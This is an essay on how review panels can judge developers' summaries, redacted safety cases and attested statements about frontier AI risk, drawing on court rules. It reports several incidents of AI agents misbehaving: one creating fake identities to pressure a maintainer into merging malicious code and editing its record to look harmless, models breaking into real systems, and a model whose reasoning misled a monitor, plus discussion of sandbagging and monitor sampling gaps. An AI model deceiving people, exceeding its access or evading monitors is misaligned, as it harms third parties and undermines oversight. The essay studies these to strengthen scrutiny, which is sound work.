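The breakdown still doesn't show how serious the actions were. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. A panel could reasonably give that run more weight than the 112 uneventful ones, since it shows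 that the behaviour is possible.

The set-up makes any rate from these runs hard to use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. A faulty prompt in some runs also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable without going out of bounds. AISI says these conditions don't reflect public use and that it can't yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, so "21% of runs" is not a forecast for the released model. The runs also affected one another, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and later agents found and used them. The usual formulas for a confidence interval assume independent runs, so they would give false precision here.

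AISI's staff discovered this after security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and they went through the records of every run. The exercise measured whether agents could solve a hacking challenge, so its success rate would not have shown that one of them was deceiving a stranger.

### What should accompany the number

The invented case has the same weakness. Suppose that 40 of the 2,000 biology prompts were in one language, and that all 12 failures came from those 40. The model would have failed on 30% of the prompts in that language and refused all 1,960 others. At the average failure rate of 0.6%, an attacker would need about 167 attempts to get one harmful answer, but an attacker who knew about the weak language would need three or four.

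The developer should therefore give the panel six things with any aggregate.

| What the panel needs | Why it matters | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | A percentage means little without the number of attempts and any exclusions | 2,000 prompts, each sent once, none left out |
| Definition of failure | Different scoring rules can give different results | Any answer containing specific help; an AI system graded them and people checked a sample |
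| Breakdown | Failures may cluster | 12 of 40 in one language, 0 of 1,960 elsewhere |
| Range | A small test can't support a precise claim | About 0.3% to 1% overall, and 18% to 45% for the weak group |
| Worst case | One severe failure may matter more than many mild ones | A description of the most harmful of the 12 answers |
| Model version and settings | The developer may have tested a different model from the one it will release | The exact version proposed for release, with its normal safeguards on |

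Most of this matches what governments already recommend. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that testers report their purpose, their method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. The last row of the table matters because developers often test a model shortly before it is final. Samadi notes OpenAI's warning that o1's final settings could make the released model perform differently from the version it had tested.

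Breakdowns can also mislead. If the 2,000 prompts were divided into 50 groups of 40 and 12 failures were scattered among them at random, two or more would land in the same group about three times in four. That group would appear to fail at least 5% of the time by chance alone. All 12 landing in one group is far too unlikely to be chance, but smaller clusters need more careful interpretation. The developer should therefore define the groups before running the test, so that nobody can choose a division afterwards that makes the results look better or worse.

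A panel bound to secrecy can usually receive all six items, but naming the weak language in public would show attackers where to try. ISED recommends matching the level of detail to the audience, so the public might learn only that one group of prompts failed 30% of the time and that the developer is working on the problem.

### Rule 1006 and the records behind a summary

Courts have a similar problem when a case depends on thousands of invoices or emails. Rule 1006 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party use a summary, chart or calculation to prove what such records contain if they are too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. The version that the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) adopted, in force since 1 December 2024, requires that party to make the originals or copies available to the other parties at a reasonable time and place. The judge can also order the party offering the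 summary to produce the records in court.

Some courts had been telling juries that these summaries were not evidence. The committee note to *Rule 1006. Summaries to Prove Content* corrects this. A summary under the rule counts as evidence, and it may be the only evidence about those records that the jury examines. The judge may still exclude it if it is inaccurate or argumentative, and must make sure all parties have a fair opportunity to evaluate it.

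The rule doesn't bind a panel on frontier AI, but it suggests when a panel can rely on a percentage without reading the logs. Jurors can rely on a summary partly because an opponent with a motive to find mistakes has had access to the originals. A developer presenting its test results to a panel may face no opponent. The organisers would have to appoint one, such as a regulator or an advocate with a statistician, and the developer would have to give that opponent the logs.

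At the reading speed assumed earlier, a checker could read a random sample of 200 of the 1,988 answers recorded as refusals in about four hours. If 20 of the 1,988 actually gave harmful help, the true refusal rate would be 98.4%, and the checker would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one of those 20.

The checker can verify a developer's percentage only if the developer has kept the logs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says summary statistics are not enough on their own and tells testers to keep a full record of the model's inputs and outputs. If an AI system graded the answers, they should keep its records too, along with the model version and settings.

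The rules also separate summaries from presentation aids. Under the new Rule 107, a chart that only helps jurors understand the evidence is not evidence, and it stays out of the jury room unless all parties agree or the judge finds good cause. A panel could treat the developer's slides the same way and take only the checked figures into its deliberations.

Rule 1006 allows summaries because records are long, but it does not permit keeping the records secret. Length justifies giving the panel a percentage instead of all 2,000 biology exchanges, but not withholding the 12 harmful answers, which take minutes to read. To withhold those, the developer would have to argue that sharing them is dangerous.

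## Redacted safety cases

A refusal rate of 99.4% supports a decision to release a model only under further assumptions, such as that attackers give up quickly or that the answers the model failed to refuse weren't very harmful. A safety case states these assumptions and connects them to the conclusion. The developer can redact parts of it and still let the panel follow the reasoning, but how much the panel can still follow depends heavily on which parts the developer removes.

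### How a safety case fits together

One common format for safety cases, Claims Argument Evidence, has three parts. The claim is what the developer wants others to accept. The evidence is the test results, records and expert opinions. The argument is the explanation of why that evidence, if sound, shows that the claim is true. Safety engineers also list defeaters, which are specific reasons why a step might fail. The developer has to answer each defeater or say how much risk it leaves and why that risk is acceptable. Every safety case also depends on assumptions about the system and the setting in which people will use it.

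In the invented case, the developer might claim that releasing the model won't noticeably raise the chance of a novice making a pathogen. It argues that the safeguards refuse almost every harmful prompt and that its monitoring closes an account after 20 such prompts. At the average failure rate of 0.6%, 20 attempts give an attacker about an 11% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. But this assumes each attacker has only one account. Someone with 25 accounts could make 500 attempts, raising the chance to about 95%. The test results can't show this problem, but a panel member who read the assumption might spot it without knowing any biology.

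| Part | In the invented case | What the panel loses if the developer blacks it out |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Release won't noticeably raise the risk from novices | It doesn't know what it is approving |
| Argument | Refusals and account closures together stop attackers | It can't tell whether the evidence is relevant |
| Assumption | Each attacker has one account | It can't challenge the assumption, and the case looks stronger than it is |
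| Evidence | The prompts, the logs and the 12 answers | It can't check the results itself, but it can ask whether such results would be enough and send someone to check them |
| Known objection | All 12 failures were in one language | It may think that nobody has found a weakness |

Hiding evidence does less damage than hiding an assumption, provided the developer still describes what the evidence shows. Some assumptions are sensitive too. For example, publishing a limit of 20 prompts per account would tell attackers when to switch accounts, so the developer could reasonably withhold the number from the public. A panel bound to secrecy should get the number, or at least learn that the safety case depends on a limit per account.

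### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind reasoned that to do such harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances. If so, it is enough to show that the model lacks one of these abilities. DeepMind supported the claim that both are necessary with published research and its own analysis of threats, and it tested Gemini for each.

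Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe their review of this case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people with backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in all. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft of their paper. Otherwise they worked from published documents.

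The reviewers could test the logic and the premises without secret material. DeepMind had argued that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy, so a model under similar oversight couldn't either. The reviewers looked for counterexamples in the news. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Ordinary checks failed at both companies, so nobody needed to be stealthy to cause the harm.

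The CrowdStrike example is the stronger of the two, because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion at which the reviewers' own definition of severe harm starts. Both were accidents, and DeepMind could reply that they don't show that someone could cause such damage on purpose. Still, a harmful change got past the people who were supposed to catch it, which is enough to put the premise in doubt. If DeepMind had published its test results but redacted the premise, no outsider could have made this objection.

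The reviewers then weighed the tests by asking whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. As an invented example, suppose that a model without stealth abilities fails a stealth test 95% of the time, while a stealthy model that hides its ability fails it 60% of the time. After a failed test, someone who started at even odds should be only about 61% confident that the model lacks the ability. The reviewers gave no numbers themselves because they thought such estimates were too subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's particular tasks, and only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. DeepMind had also not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

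Much of what they needed was missing:

- a definition of "severe harm", so they wrote their own
- whether "the model" meant only the language model or also its tools, memory and safeguards
- which teams would use it and who would oversee them, or whether "internal deployment" covered all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees
- the analysis of hazards behind the case
- how long the case would stay valid, given that developers are actively trying to improve some of the abilities it says are absent
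- whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment at all

None of these gaps was marked as a redaction, so the reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had withheld the material or never produced it.

Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case concluded that it had important shortcomings as a basis for a high-stakes deployment decision, and that tests of a model's behaviour can't provide enough assurance on their own. That standard may be stricter than the one DeepMind meant the document to meet, since it might have been only a research exercise. The reviewers also praised the case as unusually explicit and said its shortcomings reflected the state of the whole field.

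They advise a developer that withholds evidence to say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, let trusted outside reviewers see it. In the invented case, the developer would tell the panel that it holds the 12 answers, that its argument depends on none of them giving a novice real help, and that a biologist may read them, so the panel would know what to ask the biologist.

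A panel that meets for a few weekends can't match four person-months of work, and most members would lack the training. But the reviewers say that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they might have quickly rejected the case for defects they found very early, and asked for the missing material before continuing. A panel's advisers could do the same before its first session.

### Five redactions in a report on Claude Opus 4.6

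Anthropic has let METR, the nonprofit that tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, read unredacted versions of its reports. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of 2026 argues that Claude Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to contribute to a later catastrophe through its own actions. Anthropic's case has four supporting claims:

- its usual training is unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals
- its tests found no such goals in Opus 4.6
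- the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests
- its limits in hidden reasoning and long-term planning would make ambitious harm very difficult with the safeguards in place

In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed the five passages that Anthropic had blacked out, using four criteria.

| Criterion | Question | METR's finding |
|---|---|---|
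| Scope | What did the developer remove? | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
| Justification | Does the stated reason fit? | Mostly. Four passages carried the label "intellectual property protection", but one of them was only commercially sensitive. The fifth carried a public-safety label and also protected the company's operational security |
| Balance | Does the company's interest outweigh the public's? | Yes, though Anthropic could have published some of one passage at little cost |
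| Materiality | Does the hidden text bear on a disagreement with the report? | The hidden text had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

METR's wording of materiality is too narrow for a panel, because hidden text can also be the reason a reviewer agrees with the developer. This had happened a few months earlier in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The hidden passages included an estimate of how much more "effective compute" had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into earlier models. Effective compute is the amount of computation needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. The estimate was important to METR's view of how capable the model was. METR judged the redaction appropriate and material, and on its advice Anthropic added a public note saying that it had shared the figure with METR. A panel should ask a trusted intermediary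 to read passages like this.

METR's objections to the Opus 4.6 report mostly concerned reasoning that anyone could read. It rated the information as sufficient for every claim it scored on that point, but found significant problems with the reasoning behind several. For example, Anthropic relied partly on a survey in which none of 16 staff thought the model could soon be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. According to Anthropic's system card, the document it publishes with a new model, five of the 16 had at first said this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after the company followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them. This was not redacted, but a panel that read only the report would have missed it.

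METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A panel deciding before release wouldn't have that evidence.

### Information that was in neither version

METR also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. Some of the answers changed METR's findings but appeared in neither the public report nor the unredacted one.

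Anthropic used an AI model to check whether any of its training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, rewarded seeking power. According to the public report, the check failed to run on a small minority of them. METR learned privately that this was 4%, and that people had reviewed the unchecked environments and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. These and other details of the check led METR to downgrade its objection from significant to minor.

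Opus 4.6 was much less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with AI safety research. METR wanted to know why, and dropped the question once Anthropic explained. METR's readers know the explanation satisfied METR but don't know what it was.

Other answers made METR more doubtful. Anthropic told it that an experiment on whether the model could secretly complete a forbidden side task had been flawed, and that the model had probably done worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but thought it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report had undetected problems. After learning privately how the training of Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5's, METR also doubted that the older model's good behaviour was strong reassurance about the newer one. METR reworded this criticism to reveal less, because Anthropic had the right to check the review before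 publication. At the time, Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review.

METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included each private answer in its report. Even a careful check of the five redactions would have missed information in those answers that changed several findings. A panel should ask its reviewer which conclusions depend on information missing from the full report, and ask the developer to add it there, even if the public never sees it.

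A panel should check that everyone has read the same version. METR reviewed Anthropic's drafts of 11 February and 3 March separately, and dropped two significant and six minor objections because of the revisions. When METR (2026) reviewed part of another Anthropic report in May, it expected the company to update the public text afterwards, and promised a further review if any change materially affected its opinion. A panel could limit its approval to one dated version.

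### When Anthropic's policy requires an outside review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, allows Anthropic to redact a public risk report to meet legal obligations, to protect intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy, or for reasons the policy doesn't list. Anthropic promises to aim for as few redactions as possible, to disclose that each one exists, and to try to give a brief reason, which it warns will often be very general.

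Disclosing that a redaction exists can reveal very little about what was removed. For example, the contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists section 7.7 as "[Appendix redacted]", which does not indicate the appendix's subject.

The policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important in judging the overall risk, and if that omission leaves someone with only the public version unable to "meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions".

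This test is sensible because it depends on how the missing text affects the argument. One missing sentence could meet it even though ten blacked-out pages on server security might not. If the developer in the invented case hid the assumption that each attacker has one account, the panel could read everything else and still have no sound basis for agreeing or disagreeing.

The main weakness is that insiders decide whether a report counts as significantly redacted. Any one of the chief executive, the responsible scaling officer (who oversees the policy), the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (which helps govern Anthropic) can decide that it does. The chief executive and the scaling officer also approve the report, so they would be judging their own document. Anthropic does share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who could object. Before version 3.4 of the policy, all staff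 with regular security clearance were supposed to receive it.

The other condition, that the model be highly capable, is a bigger obstacle for a panel. A model meets it only by crossing Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Roughly, it must be able to replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI must plausibly have helped to double the pace of AI progress. A model could be dangerous in biology without meeting either test. The invented developer could therefore black out most of its case on pathogens without triggering a mandatory review under a policy like this one.

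The Trust can ask for a review of any report. Reviewers would then see everything except what the law prevents Anthropic from sharing, and would apply the four criteria that METR used. Anthropic asks for their public comments within 30 days of sending them the report, but does not promise to hold back the model in the meantime. A panel would need the review before it voted.

A panel could borrow the test but change who applies it. Before reading any description of the redacted passages, members would write down which facts would change their minds about each main claim. An independent checker who had read the full text would then say whether any redaction contained one of those facts. The test would depend on the panel's own doubts instead of an imagined researcher's, and the developer couldn't steer it because it wouldn't choose the questions.

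### An incident removed in full

Anthropic published another risk report on 14 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic removed one incident entirely from the public version. Readers know the incident mattered because the report included a review by Anthropic's own model, Mythos 5.

Anthropic gave the model access to internal chat channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. In a 24-minute review, the model noted that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and called the section candid and largely faithful. But it ranked the removed incident among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended. It argued that "the public record is poorer for its absence" and that Anthropic could have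 published a more abstract account.

This judgment calls for caution because Anthropic built the reviewer, chose the question and published the answer, and nobody outside the company can check whether an abstracted account would have been safe. The criticism still has some weight because Anthropic published it against its own interest. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair and said that, given more time, it would have been worthwhile to address two other criticisms in more detail. The Next Web reports no such statement about the incident.

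The same report suggests that a developer can describe a serious failure without helping an attacker. Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for 11 months, and it gave the number of conversations, the cause and the results of its search for misuse. It could share these details partly because it had already closed the gap. The removed incident may involve something Anthropic hasn't fixed, or another company's secrets, which would justify hiding the details but wouldn't explain why Anthropic couldn't say what kind of incident it was.

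If the invented developer had a similar incident, an abstracted account might read: "During an internal test, the model tried to stop our monitoring from recording what it was doing. Staff noticed after three hours. Nobody outside the company was affected. We have not fully fixed the cause. The incident weakens our claim that monitoring would catch such behaviour." This account contains nothing an attacker could copy, but it lets the panel see which step of the safety case to doubt.

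Anthropic's policy doesn't appear to have required an outside review of the August report. Removing information that is among the most revealing about a model's alignment could well make a report "significantly redacted". But Anthropic says that AI has not yet doubled the speed of its own research, so its models seem to fall below the "highly capable" threshold. The Trust had not asked for a review either. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) found several of Anthropic's claims hard to evaluate as an outsider. He welcomed how much the company had revealed, on the assumption that "they are not silently omitting the worst of it". A panel with only the public version would have to make the same assumption.

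### What two Supreme Court cases suggest about marking gaps

US courts have dealt with redactions in joint criminal trials where one of two defendants has confessed to the police. If the one who confessed doesn't testify, the other can't cross-examine him. In Bruton v. United States (1968), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors can't use such a confession if it names the other defendant, even if the judge tells the jury to ignore it when considering the other defendant's guilt. Prosecutors then began removing the names from confessions.

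In Gray v. Maryland (1998), a detective read out Anthony Bell's confession to a fatal beating and said "deleted" or "deletion" wherever Kevin Gray's name appeared. The jury also received a written copy with blanks. The Supreme Court ruled for Gray by five votes to four. Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that jurors would look at Gray and fill in the blank, and that an obvious gap could make the accusation seem more important by leading them to speculate. He suggested that the detective could have said "Me and a few other guys" instead of "Me, deleted, deleted, and a few other guys".

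Samia v. United States (2023) concerned a confession edited without obvious gaps. An agent testified that Carl Stillwell had described a time when "the other person he was with" shot a woman in a van. The other person was Adam Samia, Stillwell's codefendant. The court upheld Samia's conviction by six votes to three because the confession didn't name him directly and the judge had told the jury to consider it only against Stillwell. Justice Clarence Thomas added that removing any mention of the other person might have made Stillwell look like the only one in the van, and therefore the killer. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that jurors would easily work out who the other person was.

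These cases protect a defendant's right to question his accuser, so they don't determine what a developer may hide from a panel. A court removes a name so that jurors won't use it against the defendant, whereas a panel needs to notice a gap in a safety case and take it into account. Breyer's seamless wording would be a mistake in a safety case because the panel would not know that anything was missing. But his worry about speculation still applies, since panel members who see only a black bar may imagine anything from a trivial detail to a disaster. A neutral description, like the one in Samia, reduces the guessing and keeps the surrounding sentence accurate.

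The developer should replace each redacted passage with a short description of what was removed. For the worst of the 12 answers, the description might read: "About 300 words removed for public safety. They quote the most harmful answer in the test. Our argument assumes that this answer would not help a novice." The independent checker who samples the redactions can then confirm that the descriptions are accurate.

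Redaction marks show only where material has been removed from a document. They would not have alerted a panel to METR's private correspondence with Anthropic or to the hazard analysis missing from DeepMind's case. To find out whether the developer has left anything else out, the panel has to ask it and decide how far to trust the answer.

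## Summaries attested by the developer

An attested summary is the developer's written answer to that question, signed as accurate. In the invented case, it might be one sentence: "None of the 12 answers gave real help." The panel can't check that claim without reading the answers, so it has to rely on the signer's word and on what the signer would lose by being wrong.

### What a false statement costs

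Section 22757.12 of California's business code, part of SB 53, forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. It also forbids large developers to mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Only the state attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

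These fines are small for large developers. California counts a developer as large only if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year, so the maximum fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. If an honest summary would delay a launch and cost the company $20 million, lying and paying the fine would cost less, even if the state were certain to find out. The risk of a scandal that drives away customers and staff is probably a stronger deterrent. SB 53 also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report violations, and they are the people most likely to know that a statement is false.

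Under SB 53, the company pays the fine and no individual has to sign. In US financial reporting, by contrast, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify its periodic reports, and an officer who wilfully certifies a false one risks up to 20 years in prison. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer already approve each risk report, so a panel would at least know whom to ask to sign.

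A rating is also hard to prove false. thezvi notes that nothing strictly defines the difference between "very low", "low" and "medium" risk. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms such as existential threats. SB 53 sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A court would have to settle which risk the rating described before deciding whether it was false. A statement such as "Our filters run on all traffic" is much easier to disprove, so a panel should ask the developer to attest to facts and treat any rating as an opinion.

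### Lying, selecting and not knowing

A signer who knows that one of the 12 answers supplied the missing step in a recipe and signs the summary anyway is lying, and the statutes clearly cover this.

A signer can also mislead by leaving things out. Suppose three biologists read the 12 answers and one of them thought an answer could help an attacker. "Our review concluded that none gave real help" would be true, but the panel would never hear about the dissent. The word "misleading" in the California statute should cover this, but that helps only if somebody discovers the omission. When Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 review the draft of its August 2026 risk report, the model judged one section "more reassuring than the full record supports", according to The Next Web. That section relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, and the mechanism had failed repeatedly. The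 model also disclosed that senior people had disagreed about raising one of the risk ratings, which a one-word rating would not show.

The signer may also not know that the summary is wrong. SB 53 exempts a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. That rule is sensible, because fining honest mistakes would discourage developers from admitting them, but the panel is still misinformed.

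In the invented case, suppose that 5% of the model's real traffic comes through a partner's app where a configuration error keeps the safeguards from running. Without them, the model refuses only 80% of harmful prompts. The overall failure rate is then about 1.6% instead of 0.6%, and an attacker who uses the app needs about five attempts to get a harmful answer instead of 167. The statement "Our safeguards refused 99.4% of 2,000 prompts" is still true. The signer could attest to it in good faith, and nothing in the test results would show the problem.

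### A rating that Anthropic later corrected

In its February report, Anthropic assessed the risk that individuals or small groups with limited resources would use its models to obtain known types of chemical or biological weapon, and rated it "very low but not negligible". The protections it listed included classifiers (automatic filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen) and manual vetting of users exempt from the filters.

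When Anthropic published its statement about manual vetting, the classifiers were not running on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors converse with its models and rate the answers. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and Anthropic now says many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about. The statement described only the exemptions Anthropic knew it had granted.

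The cause was a flag meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) explains that traffic the classifiers would have flagged never reached review. Anyone who checked the review queue for worrying contractor conversations would have found none, and might have wrongly concluded that there weren't any.

In August, Anthropic revised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. It wrote that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". (It also raised its rating for misalignment, the risk from models' own behaviour, from very low to low, but because of separate cybersecurity incidents.)

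To look for harm, Anthropic ran another model, Sonnet 5, over every message people sent during the gap. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None mentioned |
| Contractors doing deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. This is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the red-teaming transcripts. If 34 of those 378 had come from someone with bad intentions, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in 20. Those transcripts matter because Anthropic also says that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have been hired by a vendor for a red-teaming role, where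 asking for dangerous biology is part of the job.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. According to rud.is's summary, Anthropic reasons that meaningful help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated use. But the 50,000 people averaged 2,660 exchanges each (133 million in total), and someone can spread weeks of work over many short conversations. So conversation length matters less than how much each person asked about biology over the whole period.

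Anthropic also concluded that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A panel should take this seriously for every other rating in the report, because an error of this type is evidence about how thoroughly the company has looked elsewhere. The correction came about four months after the gap closed. A panel that met in June and relied on the February report would have used a rating that Anthropic no longer stands by.

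### An incident that the first search missed

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Anthropic then searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open.

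Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, found Anthropic's answers to his questions insufficient. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) asked again what period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. On 9 September (the date given by Infosecurity Magazine), Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

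The July search relied on AI agents to find the relevant material, and the agents missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed those transcripts in August while gathering material for METR's planned investigation of the incidents. The figure of 141,006 was exact, but it covered only what the company had thought to include. Casar had complained that the earliest known incident, from April, went undetected for about three months. The fourth incident dated from January and had gone undetected for about seven months.

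Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or worse severity.

This second statement is much more informative than the July one because it describes where and how the company looked. The search also found the four known incidents again, which is a useful but limited check. A search that catches only 80% of such incidents would find all four about 41% of the time, and one that catches half would do so about 6% of the time. A very poor search is therefore unlikely, but there is still a fair chance that this one misses one incident in five. The check may be even weaker if the people who designed the search already knew what the four incidents looked like.

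Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said, based on the model's written reasoning, that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When researchers reran the model from points in that transcript, with clearer signs that the target was real, it usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now calls the model's reasoning biased and says it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The company already had the transcript when it made those claims. An attested summary passes on such claims without the evidence that would let a reader question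 them.

An assurance can be accurate and still leave out a lot. Anthropic had told Casar that its production safeguards would have prevented the three incidents. He replied that nobody outside the company could test this without the logs. The September analysis supported the claim for one safeguard, since the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents. A second safeguard, which blocks dangerous autonomous actions, would have stopped only two. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

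Routine monitoring also has a limited scope. Anthropic's monitors read 25% of some internal traffic but 0.2% of other traffic in which models use tools. According to rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents behind the raised misalignment rating all occurred in the part sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, a monitor has a 1 in 500 chance of reading a single harmful request. It has about an 86% chance of reading at least one request in a run of 1,000, but that request may look harmless. A developer that says its monitoring found nothing should therefore also report the sampling rate.

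Sometimes there is no record of what an AI agent intended. An honest attestation should then give the developer's belief about the intention and say that it can't be confirmed, as Anthropic did in one case. An employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on sensitive computing systems, and one of the agents that agent started deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but says it can't confirm this.

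### Questioning the analyst

In Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts (2009), prosecutors used sworn certificates from a state laboratory to prove that a substance was cocaine, without calling anyone from the laboratory to testify. The US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the analysts were witnesses and that the defendant had a right to question them. Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out that the certificates gave the result without the tests the analysts had run or the judgment involved in interpreting them. A developer's summary that says "None of the 12 answers gave real help" also leaves out the tests and the judgment behind the result.

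Two later cases dealt with substitute witnesses. In Bullcoming v. New Mexico (2011), the analyst who had measured a driver's blood alcohol was on unpaid leave for undisclosed reasons, so a colleague who hadn't observed the test testified instead. The court rejected this, again by five to four, because the colleague couldn't answer for what the analyst had done. In Smith v. Arizona (2024), a replacement expert gave his own opinion, based on an absent analyst's notes. The court reasoned that the notes could support his opinion only if they were true, so the prosecution was in effect using her statements without letting the defence question her. It sent the case back to the state court to decide whether the notes counted as testimony.

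These cases suggest that someone who read the 12 answers, rather than a head of public policy, should take a panel's questions about them. The constitutional right to confront witnesses doesn't apply, because the Sixth Amendment gives it to the accused in criminal prosecutions and a panel deciding on a release is not trying anyone. The dissenters in Melendez-Diaz worried about the burden of bringing analysts to court when few defendants really dispute the result. Scalia answered that states can make defendants say in advance whether they want the analyst to appear. A panel could similarly read the signed statements first and call only the signers it has questions for.

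Questioning also misses a lot. Annie Dookhan, a chemist at the same state laboratory that had issued the certificates in Melendez-Diaz, reported results for drug samples she had never tested. Questioning in court didn't expose her, and in 2017 the state's highest court threw out more than 21,000 drug cases that depended on her work. An honest signer who doesn't know about a gap will also answer convincingly. Asking that signer about the conclusion ("Is the risk very low?") won't reveal the gap, but asking how the developer searched for problems might. If a panel member had asked in February, "Who can use your models without the filters, and how do you know?", the signer would have had to name the systems someone had checked, and an adviser could have asked about the rest.

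### Secrecy that nobody checked

A developer may also attest that it has to keep something secret. In United States v. Reynolds (1953), the widows of three civilian engineers killed in the 1948 crash of a B-29 bomber testing secret equipment sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The government said that releasing the report would endanger national security and refused to show it even to the trial judge, who therefore ruled for the widows. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 without reading the report. It reasoned that the circumstances made the danger plausible, and that the widows could have accepted the government's offer to let them question the surviving crew.

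The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and the daughter of one of the dead engineers found it in 2000. It described an engine fire, crew mistakes and a failure to install heat shields that the Air Force had ordered to prevent fires. It contained no details of the secret equipment. Critics therefore see the case as a warning, arguing that the government used secrecy to hide negligence and that a judge who read the report would have quickly seen this.

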